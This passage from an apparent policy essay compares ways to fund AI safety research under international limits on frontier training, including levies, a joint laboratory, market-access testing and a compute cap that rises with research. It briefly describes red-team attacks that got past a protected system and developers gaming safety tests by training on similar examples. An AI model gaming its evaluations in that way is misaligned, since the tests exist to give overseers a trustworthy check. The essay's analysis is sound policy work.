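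If the world spent $90 billion a year on AI research and development, the Venice funds would need $30 billion. That is ten times the target for the UN's Global Fund for AI, which has struggled to attract any government money. The Venice scientists didn't say how much each state should give or what would happen to one that gave nothing, so free riding would be easy. They also suggest making market access depend on compliance with global safety standards. Negotiators could combine the two ideas by making contributions to the funds one of those standards.

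### A joint laboratory

Some proposals would ban the most advanced development everywhere except in one shared institution. Tolga Bilge's plan is one example. Another, described by Scholefield and colleagues, is Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal for a "Multinational AGI Consortium" with the sole right to develop models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead send a project to an international laboratory when its risk passed a "tolerable" level. If the risk passed a higher level, nobody could proceed until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

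Member states would fund the laboratory through subscriptions. The ban would give them a reason to pay, because joining would be the only legal way to get the benefits of frontier AI, and the laboratory could withhold its models from states that had not paid. Its published safety research would still help everyone, but the subscriptions would already have covered the cost.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rivals can share an expensive laboratory. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, largely by supplying components that their own companies make. This keeps jobs at home, but in 2008 Congress still provided only about $11 million of the $160 million the Bush administration had requested. The members hoped to start the reactor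 in 2016 and now expect research to begin in 2034.

Fusion is an easier subject than frontier AI because no country expects it to bring a decisive military lead within a few years. Scientists in a joint AI laboratory could take home what they learned and use it in a secret national project. Another obstacle, according to Finke, is that a successful laboratory might become powerful compared with any single state, and governments don't usually want to create such an organisation.

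### Benefits in return for limits

A leading state could also offer others something they want in exchange for accepting a limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which states that give up nuclear weapons can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the benefit might be chips or cheap access to permitted models.

Access to models is usually a better offer than chips. Once a company has trained a model, serving a few more hospitals or schools costs little compared with what the service may be worth to them. The supplier can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off customers if their government breaks the limit. Chips are harder to take back, and they increase the recipient's ability to cheat. A state given 1,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within weeks.

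The exchange fails if the recipient doubts that the supplier will keep its side of the deal. If a government closed its own AI projects, Washington might later threaten to end its access during a trade dispute. The exchange also works poorly between the two leading powers, since each can build its own models. Like any side payment, it may secure restraint without funding any safety research.

### Levies on training and on profits

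Each government could charge developers a levy on training runs above a threshold, with a higher charge for larger models, and send the proceeds to a safety fund. If Congress committed the proceeds in the same law that created the levy, the fund wouldn't depend on a new vote each year.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds already work in roughly this way. In member countries, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contributes according to the tonnage, and the government's main job is to report the amounts. Some governments fail to send their reports, so the funds cannot bill the companies. An AI fund would have the same problem, and developers might also split a training run into parts small enough to escape the charge or train in a country without one.

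A levy on training runs would mostly restrict AI or mostly raise money, depending on its rate. If ten companies each plan a $500 million training run, a 10% levy raises $500 million, provided that all ten go ahead. At 100%, perhaps only two go ahead, and the levy raises $1 billion. A rate high enough to stop all ten raises nothing, so a treaty that relied on the levy to pay its inspectors would run out of money if the levy worked as a ban.

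Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different trigger in 2020. Under their "windfall clause", an AI company would promise in advance to share any profits that made up a substantial part of world output. Even 1% of world output is more than $1 trillion, so a company risks little by promising now. But the high threshold also makes the clause a poor way to pay for safety research, because a company that earned so much would already have deployed very powerful AI, and the research needed to make that AI safe should come before deployment.

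### Testing as the price of a market

A group of countries can refuse to let companies sell models that have not passed the group's tests. Developers would pay a fee for each test, as drug companies do. The American medicines regulator charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, and the European one gets most of its income from fees. Developers would have to pay before they could sell a model, so they couldn't fall behind on payments.

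This suits middle powers, which have many customers but few frontier developers. The countries behind the Call for Control could require tests before a model is deployed in their own markets, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. They would do better to act together, because a developer that earns $2 billion a year in a bloc will pay $20 million for tests but may leave a country where it earns $5 million. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer the European Union a new model that could process images, because it found the rules there unpredictable.

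Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a stronger version in 2023. An international body would certify countries instead of companies, and its members could refuse to import goods made using an uncertified country's AI. This would put pressure on governments as well as developers. But customs officers would need to know which AI systems a foreign manufacturer had used, which may be harder than testing a model.

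Conditional market access regulates only sales, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before asking to sell it. The fees would mainly pay for testing, leaving little for research unless the countries charged well above the cost of a test. Fees that high could make the testers depend on the companies they examine.

### A limit that rises when research succeeds

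None of these designs specifies when a restriction should end. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly had rules for states that wanted to leave early. He considers "relaxation conditions" for a cap on training compute, which would rise by a step each time the parties met one of the conditions.

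He judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. The table gives his ratings on the first two criteria and lists ways to cheat. Some of these are his examples, and others follow from the design.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | How somebody could game it |
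|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Developers prepare larger runs and wait |
| Research and other preparations reach an agreed standard | High | Medium | Developers aim at the test instead of the danger |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | An opponent of AI causes an incident; a company could hide one |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required refuses to join |

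The research condition could give states a selfish reason to pay for safety. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition the parties choose, though he doesn't propose a duty to fund research. In Barrett's model, a contribution costs a state 4.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so no state contributes on its own. If the same contribution also lets the state's companies train larger models sooner, and this is worth another 4, the benefit rises to 5 and the state pays without a treaty obligation.

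The new incentive is strongest for the countries with the most advanced developers, which are also best able to do the research. It may also reduce domestic opposition, since companies that want to resume training would have a reason to lobby for the safety budget. But if one discovery can raise the cap for everyone, each state may still wait for another to fund the research. A country that is behind might prefer the cap to stay where it is while it catches up.

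Everything then depends on the test. Asking the council of experts in Finke's design for an overall estimate of catastrophic risk would cover everything that matters, but governments might disagree with the experts about what counts as a catastrophe or how much risk is acceptable. More specific questions would leave less room for dispute. Finke sketches three:

- Can developers prove mathematically that a capable system will not produce harmful output? Many of them treat this as out of reach.
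- Can well-paid attackers, given a fixed amount of time, make the system produce harmful output?
- Can researchers list the concepts a model uses internally and explain its answers from them?

Finke does not recommend any of these as sufficient by itself. In a test of the second kind that he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been the condition for raising a cap, the parties would have raised it based on safeguards that soon failed.

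### How a test could be gamed

If meeting a condition were worth billions, developers would make many attempts, and some unsafe methods would pass the test by luck. If each unsafe method has a 5% chance of passing and developers submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Requiring a second, equally reliable and independent test cuts this to about 5%. The improvement is smaller if both tests miss the same flaws, for example because the same researchers wrote them.

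Developers can also train a model on examples that resemble the test, so examiners should keep the questions secret and replace them often. Companies that want the cap raised shouldn't choose the examiners or pay them directly. A common fund could pay them instead. Contributions to it would be a modest funded obligation with a clear use, like the dues that pay for arms inspectors.

The parties could enforce those dues by raising the cap only for members that had paid. This would be better than waiting for every member to pay, which would let a state keep the cap low by withholding its money. Raising the cap in small steps, and lowering it again after a failed test, would limit the damage from a mistake. However, lowering the cap would not eliminate a dangerous model that a developer had already copied or released.

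Finke suggests that an agreement start with a five-year cap and a new organisation to draft the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what a good test looks like. However, if an extension needs the consent of a state that wants to resume training, and the cap ends without an extension, that state has a reason to delay agreement on the conditions.

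Models would still become more capable during those five years as algorithms improved, so the research would have to keep up, and a test written in the first year might be too weak by the fifth.

### The designs compared

The table sets the designs against the five obstacles from the earlier sections.

| Design | Free riding | Detection | Enforcement | Domestic approval | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
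| A third of research budgets | Outsiders use the results | Accounts show the amount, not the purpose | National law only | Developers resist | Each state funds its own research |
| Venice funds | Severe; no fixed shares | Easy | None as proposed | Votes on very large sums | Low for verification research |
| Joint laboratory | Members can exclude non-payers | Secret rival projects are hard to find | Loss of access | Yearly votes; companies lose their best work | Severe |
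| Benefits for limits | One leader may leave the cost to another | Easy for cloud services, hard for chips | Supplier can stop | Cheap if companies have spare capacity | Little use between leaders |
| Levy on training | Developers can move | As hard as a training limit | Tax law | One hard vote | Rivals may refuse to match it |
| Windfall clause | Companies can decline | Profits can move abroad | Contract or tax law | Easy while profits are distant | Pays after the race |
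| Conditional market access | Outsiders learn from the tests | Misses models kept for internal use | Strong in a large market | Fees, not taxes | Works without the leaders' consent |
| Cap that rises with research | Weaker, since payers want the cap raised | Depends on a test people can game | Cap stays in place | Companies support the research, not the cap | A laggard may prefer delay |

Conditional market access is the most practical of these to start with, because countries can adopt it without the United States and China, and developers pay before they sell. However, it is the least restrictive option and doesn't cover models that are never sold. The rising cap links money to restriction most closely, but it needs both the United States and China to accept it. Market access could help prepare for a later cap, since testers paid from market fees would gain experience with the kind of examination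 the cap would need.

### Whether money would delay a ban

Combining restrictions with funding could take too long if companies may build an uncontrollable system within a few years. Governments might agree within months to ban training models above a given threshold, then spend years arguing over who pays for the research. The delays over the pandemic treaty's annex and the UN's AI fund make this a serious worry. Requiring developers to fund safety research can also weaken the restriction. A developer that spends a third of its budget on safety will claim it has earned the right to continue, and some of that research will make its models more capable.

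One argument for funding research alongside a ban is that the ban otherwise has no agreed way to end. Finke notes that MIRI's proposal lists several conditions that should be met first, including a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project. Somebody has to pay for the work needed to meet them. Until then, better algorithms and cheaper chips make the ban harder to police each year, and the countries losing money from it can expect relief only by leaving.

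This reply doesn't persuade people who believe that nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI, since they don't want the ban to end. It is also possible that governments and philanthropists would fund the research without being required to, though the existing pools contain only $56 million.

Much of the dispute is about timing, and the ozone treaty may offer a way round it, since its limits came three years before its fund. An AI ban could start before the parties agreed on the size of a research fund, but it would need money for inspectors from the outset, because otherwise no party would know whether the others were complying. The first text would therefore need a small assessed budget for verification and a deadline for agreeing on the rest of the funding. Missing the deadline would need to have a consequence, such as the loss of a vote for a state that blocked every proposal. Otherwise,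 the research fund might never be set up.
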